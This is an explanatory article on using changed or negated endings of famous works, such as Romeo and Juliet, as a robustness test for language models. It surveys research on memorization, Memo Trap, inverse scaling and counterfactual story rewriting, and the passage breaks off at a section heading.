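# Changing a famous ending: negation and counterfactual edits as a robustness test for text generators

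## What does a changed ending test in a text generator?

A changed-ending test checks whether a text generator follows an instruction that contradicts a story it has learned. The tester names a well-known work, says that it now ends differently, and asks for the new version. In Shakespeare's *Romeo and Juliet*, for example, Romeo believes that Juliet is dead and drinks poison beside her in the family tomb. Juliet wakes from a drugged sleep, finds him, and stabs herself. A tester might tell the generator that they both live and ask for the last act. The deaths are the *original outcome*, the ending in the well-known text, and survival is the *changed outcome*, the ending the tester asks for.

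A changed ending tests whether a text generator follows what the user has typed when it conflicts with what the generator learned in training. The same conflict arises when a user gives it an amended version of a standard contract and asks it to reproduce the amended terms. No large published study seems to have tested current systems with inverted endings of famous literary works, so most of the evidence comes from closely related tests.

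### How a language model comes to know an ending

The text generators in question are large language models. Such a model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, in which each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it:

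P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

In this procedure, whether Juliet lives depends on a long series of small word choices rather than a separate decision about the ending. A model that first writes out a plan, as many current ones can, may decide the ending earlier.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples to produce a "base model", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Each text example slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the token that came next a little more probable. A passage that occurs once barely changes the weights. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that models seldom memorise rarely duplicated text, and that memorisation increases more than proportionally with the number of copies.

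In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on a large English corpus into which they had inserted chosen passages, biographies and test questions, each between 0 and 256 times. Because they controlled the number of copies, they could show that repetition itself strengthens memorization. They also trained models on paraphrases of the biographies. At high copy counts, the larger of these was better at supplying a fact about a person from the name alone than the model that had seen exact duplicates. Much of what people have written about *Romeo and Juliet* is summary, essay and allusion, which describe the deaths in many different words. If plots behave like biographies, which Wei and colleagues did not test, a model should learn that the lovers die independently of learning the verse.

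A model's *parametric memory* is the information it retains from training, as opposed to the information in its prompt. Its *prior* for a continuation is the probability it assigns to that continuation before anyone adds an instruction to change it. To measure something close to this prior, Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, took short fragments from 37 popular texts, including *Romeo and Juliet*, and counted how often each of 56 models supplied the exact next word. The order of difficulty was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 between pairs, where 1 means the same order. On obscure recent works the correlation was 0.43, but that figure is noisy because there were only four works to rank. A tester can therefore expect almost any model to have a strong prior on a famous text. However, Nikolić measured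 recall of exact wording, and a model may be able to report that Romeo dies without being able to recite the speech.

A base model only continues text. A University of New Mexico explainer gives base and tuned versions of one small model the same message from a person overwhelmed with work; the base version isn't trained to treat it as half of a conversation. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they show the model good responses to requests and reward the outputs that people prefer. This *instruction tuning* leads the model to treat "write a version in which they live" as a request.

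Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, found that an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 recited almost nothing from nine books, but a little further training brought much of the text back. *Romeo and Juliet* then ranked third among 32 books, with a median overlap of 0.76 on a scale where 1 means identical wording. They conclude that instruction tuning mainly changes how a model interacts with users and has much less effect on what it has memorised. A tuned model has therefore both learned the original ending and been trained to do as the user says.

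### Four requests that look alike

A user who wants the lovers to survive can ask for it in at least four ways, which are easy to confuse.

| Request | Example | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| State the new ending | "Romeo and Juliet live." | How they come to survive |
| Negate the old ending | "Romeo and Juliet do not die." | What happens instead |
| Forbid the old ending | "Do not let Romeo and Juliet die." | What happens instead, and how far the ban reaches |
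| Change an earlier event | "The friar's letter reaches Romeo in time." | Whether the ending changes, and into what |

For these two characters, "they live" and "they do not die" mean the same thing. With most other endings, *negation*, meaning wording that denies something, does not specify what happens instead. "Cinderella does not marry the prince" leaves her fate open, so the model has to invent an outcome as well as avoid one. Negation also puts the unwanted word in the prompt, since "die" appears in "they do not die" but not in "they live".

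A *prohibition* is an instruction not to write something. "They do not die" describes events in Verona, while "do not let them die" is a rule for whoever tells the story. Testers need to decide whether the rule bans the word "death" or the outcome before they can mark a sentence such as "Romeo breathed his last", which is allowed under the first ban but not the second.

A *counterfactual edit* explicitly changes one event in a known text, and later events must then be consistent with the change. Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*, collected 29,849 such rewritings, each based on a five-sentence story. One person replaces the second sentence with one that contradicts it. Another person, who isn't told how the story should now end, revises the last three sentences as lightly as possible until the story makes sense again. For example, if Pierre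 goes to Halloween as a werewolf instead of a vampire, the second person has to remove his black cape.

A request to change an earlier event is more demanding and also harder to mark, because the change need not save anyone. In the actor David Garrick's eighteenth-century version of the play, which the Library of Congress describes in *An Alternate Ending to Romeo and Juliet*, Juliet wakes after Romeo has taken the poison but before he dies. They share a 67-line farewell scene, and then he dies. Publishers reprinted this version for more than a century. So if a user says only that Juliet wakes early, a model can still have Romeo die without making a mistake. If the user instead said that the friar's letter arrives, Romeo would know that Juliet was asleep and would have no reason to buy poison, so the usual tomb scene would be much harder to justify.

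### Three ways to fail

*Reversion* is output that gives the original outcome although the user asked for the changed one. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) contains an example that can be recognized without literary judgement. In the original story, Kimmy's plane lands in Paris, and she and her classmates go shopping and see the sights. In the altered story, the plane crashes over the ocean and kills everyone on board. A fine-tuned version of the model Olmo continued the altered story with the original ending, word for word, including museums, shopping, historical sites and "Kimmy was very excited." The base version also failed, producing only a remark that nobody was left alive to be excited instead of a story. A human writer given the same task wrote that Kimmy's parents planned her funeral.

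*Drift* is output that starts with the change and later contradicts or undoes it, so it appears only when the output is long enough. For example, Juliet wakes in time and the lovers slip out of the tomb, but two pages later their fathers make peace over the bodies and Montague promises a golden statue of Juliet, as he does in the play. Generating text token by token could cause this. Every sentence in which the lovers are alive makes their survival more probable in the next one, but every famous scene also makes whatever Shakespeare wrote after it more probable.

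*Over-editing* is output that makes the requested change but also alters parts of the story that the change did not affect. For example, a version of *Romeo and Juliet* in which the lovers live might also drop the feud and Mercutio's duel for no stated reason. Qin and colleagues asked for minimal edits because a writer who understands what an event causes should also know what it doesn't affect. Developers also treat over-editing as a misreading of the user's request. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, says requests should be read "neither too literally nor too liberally". Its example is a user who asks for better flow in an essay and gets substantive changes to its content.

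Training a model not to over-edit can encourage it to revert to the original ending. Qin and colleagues had people rate rewritten endings on a three-point scale. Their best model, trained on human rewrites, scored 2.62 for staying close to the original plot, slightly above the human writers' 2.55, but it scored 1.82 for respecting the change, against 2.52 for the humans. It had apparently learned to copy or paraphrase the original ending. The model was a version of GPT-2, so its scores don't show how current models perform, but any test that rewards closeness to the original encourages the same shortcut.

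### Why reciting the play cannot pass

A model can tell how *Romeo and Juliet* ends by recall alone. If the user asks for a version in which the lovers live, recalling Shakespeare's ending gives a wrong answer, however fluent. Most robustness tests check that the output stays the same when the tester rewords a question or adds a typo, so a model that ignored small edits altogether would do very well on them. A changed-ending test instead checks that the output changes when a small edit changes what the user is asking for.

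Older experiments suggest that models do worse even on mechanical tasks when the right answer is improbable text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the correct answer was probable and 13% when it was improbable. When the correct answer was an odd sentence such as "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", the models more often produced a similar but more probable sentence. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did better but was still less accurate on improbable answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that its cipher accuracy was 92% on the most probable answers and 47% on the least probable. Both models are long out of date, and a cipher has exactly one solution, whereas there are countless ways to write a story in which Romeo lives. These accuracies therefore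 do not carry over to stories, though the direction of the effect is more likely to.

Writers have long retold *Romeo and Juliet* so that the lovers survive, and a model may have learned some of those versions. It might therefore pass the test by recalling one of them, even though recalling Shakespeare's ending would fail.

### Fame and instruction in odds

A little arithmetic shows how the two forces could combine. Suppose that only two outcomes are possible, and express the model's leaning towards the original one as odds. Then:

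posterior odds = prior odds × strength of the instruction

This is Bayes' rule in its odds form. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe the effect of a prompt in the same way, as the prior odds of a behaviour multiplied by how much better the prompt fits that behaviour than its alternative. They fitted the rule to small models given up to 128 examples of a persona in the prompt, which is quite different from a single sentence about a plot. The numbers below are illustrative and assume an instruction that shifts the odds 1,000-fold towards the changed outcome, so its strength in the formula is 1/1,000.

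| Prior odds for the original outcome | Posterior odds | Reversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.001 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 99 to 1 | 0.099 to 1 | 9% |
| 9,999 to 1 | about 10 to 1 | 91% |

In this model, the instruction is equally strong in every row, so the whole difference between 9% reversion on a famous play and 0.1% on an unknown story comes from the prior. A tester who saw both results might wrongly conclude that the generator had followed the instruction less carefully on the play. A tester who tried only unknown stories would see no problem at all. Reducing reversion to 1% in the 99-to-1 case would require an instruction almost ten times as strong.

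The formula treats the ending as a single draw, which suits reversion better than drift, because a long story can drift back at many points. If the chance of drifting back were 1% at each of ten independent points, about one story in ten would do so at least once.

### What a pass leaves open

Even a generator that reverts to the original ending 9% of the time gets about ten stories out of eleven right, so one correct ending is weak evidence that the next will be correct. A correct ending also doesn't show that the writing is good, since a flat paragraph in which Juliet wakes, Romeo puts down the poison and both go home would pass.

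Causal understanding is harder to test, because a model can include a change and still get its consequences wrong. In one of the stories that Qin and colleagues used, Rob trips over another player at soccer, apologises to him, and goes on to play the best game of his life. The edit has Rob take up the guitar instead. Their trained model wrote that he "accidentally tripped over the guitar during the song", that the other person was mad, and that Rob ended up playing the best song of his life. The new ending mentions the guitar throughout but still follows the events of the soccer match. A keyword check would accept it, but few readers would. Changing an earlier event tests causal understanding better than stating the new ending does, since the model has to produce the consequences itself. With a play as widely discussed as *Romeo and Juliet*, though, the model may already have met the same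 what-if in an essay.

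## How strongly do well-known texts and habitual endings pull on a model?

A model can lean towards an ending because it has memorized how that particular work ends or because it tends to end most stories that way. For *Romeo and Juliet* the two influences could conflict, since the play is a tragedy and the model's habitual ending may be a reconciliation. Researchers have measured memorization of texts much more thoroughly than habitual endings.

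### How much of a novel a model can reproduce

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, measured how much of thirteen published books they could recover from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word and came in the right order. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The longest passage, from Gemini, was 9,070 words long.

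These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed between models. GPT-4.1 also refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may understate how much it has memorized.

Claude produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, three other books in the study, so its memory of them extends to the last pages, which a changed-ending test would alter. Most runs on the books still in copyright produced 10% or less, typically following part of the first chapter before diverging from the text. Even these low figures probably overstate what models remember of an average novel, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that earlier research had found to be heavily memorised by another model, Llama 3.1 70B. They recovered nothing from *The Duchess War* (2012) or from their control, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training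 data of all four models ended. The control makes it hard to argue that the models were just guessing what a novelist would write.

For a changed ending, memory of the plot matters more than memory of the wording. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that output which did not match a book word for word still often repeated its events, themes and names. GPT-4.1's version of the opening of *A Game of Thrones* contained no passage long enough to count as a match, but a pale shape still slips between the trees, and the young knight Ser Waymar fights the Others and falls, as he does in the novel. They looked at such text only informally and warn against drawing strong conclusions from it. If the pattern is general, a model that fails to reproduce a book's wording may still have trouble changing its ending.

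However, Ahmed and colleagues had asked the models for the original text, so a model that followed the original plot was doing as asked. Their results show how much of the original the models could draw on, but not how readily they would depart from it.

### Hiding a story behind new names

Making a work harder to recognise can show how much a model relies on remembering it. In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) took six tests of story understanding based on television shows, films and novels, and replaced the characters' names with names from another culture. Sheldon and Amy became Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang, for example, while the events and dialogue stayed the same. Jiang and Ferraro compared the scores of GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek V3 on the original and renamed versions, running each model three times.

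Accuracy fell most on a task where the model has to work out who is talking in a scene without speaker labels. GPT-4o fell from 78.2% to 32.0%, a drop of 46.2 points, though the paper's abstract gives it as 45.2%. Llama fell from 61.4% to 31.9% and DeepSeek from 60.8% to 29.7%. Scores on the other five tests fell by 2.8 to 17.2 points. GPT-4o lost only 4 points on questions about the personalities of characters in novels.

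Volunteers who answered the same kinds of question scored within 2.2 points of each other with either set of names, so renaming did not make the questions harder for people. It may still have made them harder for models in some way besides keeping them from relying on memory, for instance if a model has trouble processing Chinese names in American sitcom dialogue.

The speaker task is also a special case, because its answers are the characters' names. It normally helps a model to know how Sheldon talks, but after the renaming the model has to connect that way of talking with a new name. Jiang and Ferraro supplied short character descriptions to make this possible, but they hardly changed the results. The smaller drops on the other tests are probably a better guide to how much ordinary story understanding depends on recognising the story.

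In a second experiment, which is closer to a user's request for a new ending, Jiang and Ferraro kept the names and told the models to identify speakers from relationships, events and personality rather than retrieve the lines from memory. Accuracy fell by about 10%. It barely changed when they told the models to rely on direct recall, which suggests that the models were already relying on it. The instruction to disregard memory had some effect, but much less than renaming the characters. The comparison with changed endings is imperfect, because memory gave the right answer in this task, whereas a model asked to let Juliet survive has to depart from the ending it remembers.

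### The memo trap

The closest precursor to the changed-ending test is Memo Trap, a task by Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu that asks the model for a single word. It was entered in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Inverse Scaling* as one of eleven winning tasks, which they chose from 99 submissions. A typical item tells the model to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow", for which the familiar ending is "fonder".

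The testers compare the probabilities the model assigns to "heavy" and "fonder", without having it write anything. They mark it right if "heavy" is more probable, so random guessing would score 50%. The task has 936 items, and people who checked a sample agreed with the expected answer every time.

Most model families did steadily worse as their training compute increased. Two families, OPT and PaLM, improved slightly at their largest sizes, but both started above chance and finished below it. GPT-4 also scored below chance, and lower than every GPT-3 model.

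McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models draw more strongly on their training. The odds formula from the previous section shows that a larger model can therefore fail where a smaller one succeeds, even if it responds more strongly to the instruction. Suppose that a small model favours "fonder" by 3 to 1 without the instruction, and that the instruction shifts the odds 4-fold towards "heavy". The odds of "fonder" fall to 0.75 to 1, so the model gets the item right. Suppose also that a large model, trained on many more copies of the saying, favours "fonder" by 99 to 1. Even if the instruction shifts its odds 20-fold, five times as much as for the small model, "fonder" is still favoured by about 5 to 1 and the model gets the item wrong.

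The same problem appeared in tasks that did not involve famous sayings. One winning task redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit. Another asked models to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors", and larger models more often corrected the mistake. Accuracy on this second task fell more steeply with model size in two families that developers had tuned on human ratings of model output. Instruction tuning, at least as developers practised it then, did not reliably reduce models' tendency to produce probable text instead of what the prompt asked for.

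McKenzie and colleagues also point out a weakness in Memo Trap. A model that prefers "fonder" might go on to write a longer ending that starts with the familiar word and then departs from it. "Absence makes the heart grow fonder and the suitcase heavy" would satisfy the instruction, but the scoring would count it as a failure.

### The curve turns upward

Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google found in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) that the decline did not continue indefinitely. They tested four sizes of PaLM, the largest trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. They also tried adding one solved example to the prompt, with or without the reasoning that led to its answer. The table gives the models' accuracy on Memo Trap, with model size in billions of parameters (weights).

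| Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| With one solved example | 55.1% | 53.1% | 69.7% | 65.9% |
| With one solved example and its reasoning | 4.5% | 77.1% | 90.4% | 82.5% |

With the instruction alone, the largest model regained some of the lost accuracy but still scored below chance and below the smallest model. The solved example made far more difference than the extra size. In the bottom row, the models had to write out their reasoning and answer instead of having two options compared. The smallest model was probably too weak to do this, which would explain its 4.5%.

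Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that each of these tasks contains an easier task that distracts models from the real one. In Memo Trap, the easier task is reciting the saying. On their account, a small model can neither recite the saying nor follow the instruction, a medium-sized model can recite it, and a large enough model can follow the instruction instead. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

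*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) examined whether models do better or worse when they reason for longer before answering. On Memo Trap, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini improved with longer reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it, and its performance then held steady as the reasoning grew longer. Claude's result suggests that longer reasoning alone is not enough to stop a model from falling back on a familiar phrase.

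### When the familiar ending is missing

*Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (Mensa, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models of that generation on 100 common Italian proverbs. The models were given the opening of each proverb and asked to choose its exact ending from a list. One version of the list included the true ending, while the other left it out, making "none of the other answers" the right choice. Each model answered every question three times, and the majority answer counted.

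| Model | True ending on the list | True ending removed |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98% | 86% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 94% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | 6% |

Nearly all of these models could identify the correct endings of the proverbs, but many chose a wrong ending when the correct one was not on the list. Reasoning reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 repeatedly mentioned the correct ending in their written reasoning, yet sometimes failed to detect that it was missing from the list.

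The wrong answers were usually literal synonyms, the equivalent of "actions speak at higher volume compared to speech". These made up 87% of o3's errors. A model may choose one because its meaning is close enough, or because it treats the wording as the user's mistake. Mensa and colleagues had seen models respond as if users had made such mistakes, so they added to the prompt that the options contained no typing errors. Still, when Claude Sonnet 4 answered without reasoning, 31% of its errors were endings that reversed the proverb's meaning, which are harder to explain as near misses.

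Memory can influence how a model responds to a prompt, but in one case the prompt's list of endings seems to have changed what a model remembered. The Italian counterpart of "out of sight, out of mind" says that someone far from the eyes is far from the heart. The list included "close to the heart" as a false ending. Qwen 3 reasoned that this was the traditional wording, noticed that it made little sense, and chose it anyway.

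The models in this experiment weren't told that a proverb's ending had changed. The experiment therefore tests whether a model notices that the familiar ending is absent, which is a different skill from writing a new one on request. The models are from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, but *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found that newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often still looked for a trick in questions that contained none.

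Another reason not to apply these percentages to stories is that the earlier words of a proverb make one last word overwhelmingly likely. In a play, a writer who wants Juliet to live can prepare for it over several pages, and by the last scene her survival may be the most natural continuation. But a longer text also gives the model more room to drift from the instruction. Memo Trap therefore supports the claim that a familiar text can keep a model from following a plain instruction, but a tester can't use it to predict how often this will happen with a play.

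### The endings that models write by habit

A model may favor certain endings even for a story it has never seen, where memory can't explain the choice. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the first part of Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!" and had it write 100 continuations. The narrator is hurrying to the station through a strange town and asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's continuations resembled this. In 50 of them the policeman told the narrator to take the second left, in 18 the second right, and in others he walked with the narrator to show him the way. Sixteen continuations used a bakery as a landmark.

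A model therefore does not always favour the original ending. GPT-4 favoured a helpful policeman, so either it had not memorised Kafka's ending or its habitual ending outweighed the memorised one. If asked for a new version in which the policeman gives directions, GPT-4 would probably produce one, but only because it would have written that version anyway. Before using a story in a test, a tester therefore needs to find out how the model ends it without being asked for a change.

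Xu and colleagues went on to measure repetition across 100 stories, which they cut into about 3,700 segments. Some of the stories came from Reddit and others were plot summaries of television episodes, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote their own stories from the same prompts. For each segment, they cut the story off at every earlier point and had a model write several new continuations from there. They then asked GPT-4 whether each continuation contained a similar event. If pⱼ is the share of continuations that did so when the model saw only the first j segments, the uniqueness of segment i is:

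uniqueness = −(λ log p₁ + λ² log p₂ + … + λⁱ⁻¹ log pᵢ₋₁) / (λ + λ² + … + λⁱ⁻¹)

The constant λ is less than 1, so the earliest cuts count most. If a model keeps producing an event after seeing very little of the story, the event comes from the model rather than the story. An event's score is 0.69 if half of the continuations contain it at every cut, and 4.6 if only one in a hundred does.

The stories by GPT-4 and Llama 3 consisted largely of plot elements that recurred across continuations and even across the two models. The models rarely reproduced human-written plots. The scores agreed moderately well with people's ratings of how surprising a segment was. Both models are old, and newer ones may vary their plots more.

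A model that repeats its endings could be repeating happy or tragic ones, so repetition alone doesn't show which kind it tends to write. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) offers some evidence about the direction. It bases the conclusion in its title on a dataset of 1,500-word stories for 252 nationalities, generated with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A stable ending can still be unhappy, as when a story leaves an unhappy family exactly as it was. But tragedies usually end with an irreversible loss, which a model that favours stability should tend to avoid.

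### Saving Juliet may be easier than killing Beatrice

If models do lean towards gentle endings, it should be easier to turn a tragedy into a happy story than to do the reverse. When a user asks for a *Romeo and Juliet* in which the lovers live, the model's memory of the play makes that ending less likely, but its habit of writing gentle endings makes it more likely. *Much Ado About Nothing* ends with Beatrice and Benedick about to marry, so if a user asks for a version in which Beatrice dies, both memory and habit make the requested ending less likely.

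Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose that memory alone favours the original outcome by 99 to 1 in both plays, that habit favours a happy ending by 5 to 1, and that the two influences are independent, so their odds multiply. As in the earlier example, the instruction shifts the odds 1,000-fold.

| Request | Prior odds for the original outcome | Reversion |
|---|---|---|
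| Make the tragedy happy | 99 ÷ 5, about 20 to 1 | 2% |
| Make the comedy tragic | 99 × 5 = 495 to 1 | 33% |

A fairly mild habit would thus make reversion about seventeen times as common in one direction as in the other. The assumption of independence is questionable, though. A model may write gentle endings only when it has no particular text to follow, in which case the habit would matter little for plays this famous. If writers have rescued Juliet more often than they have killed Beatrice, those retellings could also produce a difference between the two plays, even in a model with no general preference for happy endings.

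None of the experiments described here compares making a sad ending happy with making a happy ending sad. Xu and colleagues and Rettberg and Wigers studied what models write without being asked to change a known ending, and Memo Trap does not distinguish happy endings from sad ones. A direct comparison would need tragedies and comedies that a model remembers equally well, with the same form of request for each. Until then, a good result on *Romeo and Juliet* deserves some suspicion, because a model that tends to write happy endings could save the lovers even if the instruction had little effect.

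## Do models carry a changed event through to the end of a story?

People often ask chatbots to change stories they already know. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) sorted 573,453 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and found that 195,271 (34%) included requests for fiction. Many users began with a "What if...?" question, such as what would happen if Arya, a girl in *Game of Thrones* who prefers swords to sewing, were a lady.

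There is much less evidence on whether models then write the story the user asked for. For famous works, the only evidence is a few informal trials. Most of what researchers know comes from very short, little-known stories.

### Trials on famous works

Most published attempts to change a famous ending are entertainment. Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT to rewrite the ending to 7 classic holiday movies* covers films such as *Home Alone* and *Elf*. For *We had ChatGPT write 10 alternate endings to Game of Thrones* (2023), Winter Is Coming asked, among other endings, for a different one that was as bleak as possible. In ChatGPT's version, Daenerys defeats Jon Snow, becomes sole ruler and burns entire cities with her dragons, until an advisor assassinates her. In the television series she also burns a city, and Jon, her ally and lover, kills her. The new ending repeats much of the original without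 breaking the instruction, which did not require Daenerys to live.

Oram (2023), in *Testing the ability of generative AI to write movie and TV plots*, did specify an outcome. George Eliot's novel *The Mill on the Floss* ends with a brother and sister, Tom and Maggie Tulliver, drowning in a flood. Oram pasted a plot summary from Wikipedia into ChatGPT and asked for a continuation in which they "do not die in a flood". A second prompt also asked for a surprising, dramatic plot, and a third asked for Tom to become friends with his enemy Philip Wakem. The siblings survived in all three stories. This is weak evidence, since even a model that reverted to the original ending 30% of the time would keep them alive in all three stories about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

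All three stories kept the flood, and Oram complained that a reasonable human author would have removed it. But the negation required only that the characters not die in the flood, so a story could either let them survive it or remove it. ChatGPT made the smaller edit by keeping the flood, so a tester who wants it removed has to ask for that.

The friendship was a harder request because something has to bring two enemies together. ChatGPT had Philip pull Tom and Maggie out of the river, after which they forgave their past grievances. It also had Philip regret forcing Maggie to give him up, whereas in the novel Tom forces her. The story included both requested changes, but it also altered a fact that neither change affected. That is either over-editing or a mistake about the plot.

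The ChatGPT of 2023 is long out of date. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 prompts to compare their own book-writing model with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their main comparison measures writing quality, though, and a well-written chapter can still kill a character whom the user wanted to save. Their model would be interesting to test because they trained it to reproduce about 6,000 public-domain books, starting with the 300 most downloaded from the online library Project Gutenberg. That training may improve its prose, but it also repeats the original endings that users are likely to want changed.

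No one seems to have published a figure for how often a current model reverts to the original when a user changes the ending of a famous work. No one seems to have compared famous works with obscure stories that have similar plots, either. That comparison would show how much of the failure comes from fame.

### Replacing one sentence

The main evidence comes from TimeTravel, a dataset of rewritten five-sentence stories by Qin and colleagues. Models, like the human writers, must revise the last three sentences of a story to fit a new second sentence. The new sentence must stay on the same topic, fit the first sentence, and rule out at least one sentence of the original ending, so a model that repeats that ending always fails.

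In one story, Ana wants her baby girl's ears pierced. She takes the baby to a studio, fastens tiny diamond studs into the piercings, and loves the earrings. In the replacement sentence, Ana doesn't like the idea of pierced ears. The person who rewrote the ending had Ana stick tiny diamond stickers to the baby's ears and love the fake earrings. The writer kept most of the story but had to work out which parts depended on the piercing.

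Qin and colleagues asked people to rate 100 endings from each of 14 model versions on three-point scales. The table shows some of the results. GPT is the predecessor of GPT-2.

| Writer | Saw the original ending | Respects the change | Stays close to the original plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, no further training | No | 2.05 | 1.62 |
| GPT-2 medium, trained on similar stories | No | 2.07 | 1.79 |
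| GPT-2 medium, trained on human rewrites | Yes | 1.82 | 2.62 |
| GPT, trained on human rewrites | Yes | 1.46 | 2.69 |
| People | Yes | 2.52 | 2.55 |

The models trained on human rewrites had seen thousands of correct answers, yet their endings fit the changed event less often than those of a GPT-2 with no special training. Qin and colleagues conclude that more examples of this kind would not solve the task. The second column suggests that the trained models also did worse because they had the old ending to copy. The models in the first two rows received only the opening sentence and the changed one, and their endings fit the change more often but strayed from the plot.

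In another story, the narrator calls Carly to ask her on a date and gets voicemail. The narrator then texts her that they should talk soon, she asks why, and the narrator admits to liking her. In the changed version, Carly says they should just stay friends. The GPT-2 model trained on rewrites had the narrator text her that "we should just stay friends soon". She asks why, and the story still ends "I told her I liked her." The model inserted the new fact into the old sentences without changing what the narrator does next to fit the rejection.

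A tester can hide an obscure story's original ending by leaving it out of the prompt, but this doesn't work for *Romeo and Juliet* because the model learned the ending in training.

### Why copying scores well

Researchers often grade generated text automatically with measures such as BLEU-4, which counts the sequences of up to four words that the text shares with a reference written by a person. Across 800 endings, Qin and colleagues found that BLEU-4 correlated at 0.68 with people's ratings for staying close to the plot, but at −0.18 with their ratings for respecting the change. A high BLEU-4 score can therefore be misleading. The GPT model in the table had the highest score, 80 against 65 for human writers, but the lowest rating for respecting the change.

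This happens because a careful rewrite keeps most of the original words. A model that copies the old ending therefore matches most of the human rewrite and misses only the few words that had to change.

Girard and Piccardi (2026), in *DTO*, tested two later models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on TimeTravel. The models' endings were usually more similar to the original ending than to the human rewrite. With no example in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 46.9 for similarity to the rewrite and about 55 for similarity to the original on ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.

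This result is not a rate of reversion, because a correct rewrite can score as if it had reverted to the original. Two people who each change a different handful of words in the same ending may both produce versions closer to the original than to each other.

One of Girard and Piccardi's examples is more informative than the averages. In the original story, Julie's teammate Ashley passes her the ball and Julie scores the winning goal. In the changed version, Julie is watching from the stands. With no example in the prompt, GPT-4o wrote that Ashley had the ball and scored while Julie cheered. When the prompt included a solved example chosen for its similarity, GPT-4o wrote that Ashley "passed her the ball" and that the shot went just wide, so the game ended in a tie. Julie seems to be back on the pitch, and the team no longer wins, although the change did not require a different result. This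 second ending is worse than the first but scored higher on ROUGE-L, 66.7 compared with 58.2.

### Grading what happens in the story

*Retell, Reward, Repeat* replaces word overlap with judgements about the events. It gives each of 50 TimeTravel stories four endings, three by small open models and one by a person. Three annotators rated the 200 stories without knowing who had written each ending. All three worked on the paper, but two had no part in training the models.

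The annotators rated each story on three criteria. A *logical* story contains no contradictions, a *rational* story has causally connected events, and a *complete* story is as finished as the original. The overall score is the lowest of the three ratings, since a story that fails on one criterion is not much use even if it does well on the others.

They also rated each text's "narrativity", meaning how much of a typical story structure it contains, using a scheme from the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov. In a full story, something disrupts a stable situation, someone notices, someone tries to put it right, and a new stable situation follows. Texts with more of these stages score higher, up to 5.

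The annotators rated the human endings above the models' endings on all of these measures, but often disagreed about particular stories. The average correlation between one annotator's ratings and the median of the other two was 0.46 for rationality, 0.40 for completeness and only 0.24 for logic. In one story, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, finds he has forgotten his money, and looks for something else he can afford. One annotator called this a contradiction, because without money he can afford nothing. Another assumed that Evan had forgotten the money for the bicycle but still had his usual cash. Readers could disagree in the same way about a Romeo who drinks the poison and lives. Some would call it a contradiction, while others would assume the apothecary had sold him a weak dose.

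The paper also tests three LLM judges. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of the three annotators. That compares well with the 0.40 a typical annotator reached, although the annotator was compared with a median of two people, which is a less steady target. Gemini's correlation was lowest, at 0.34, for logic, the criterion that should catch a dead character who reappears.

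### Rewarding endings instead of imitating them

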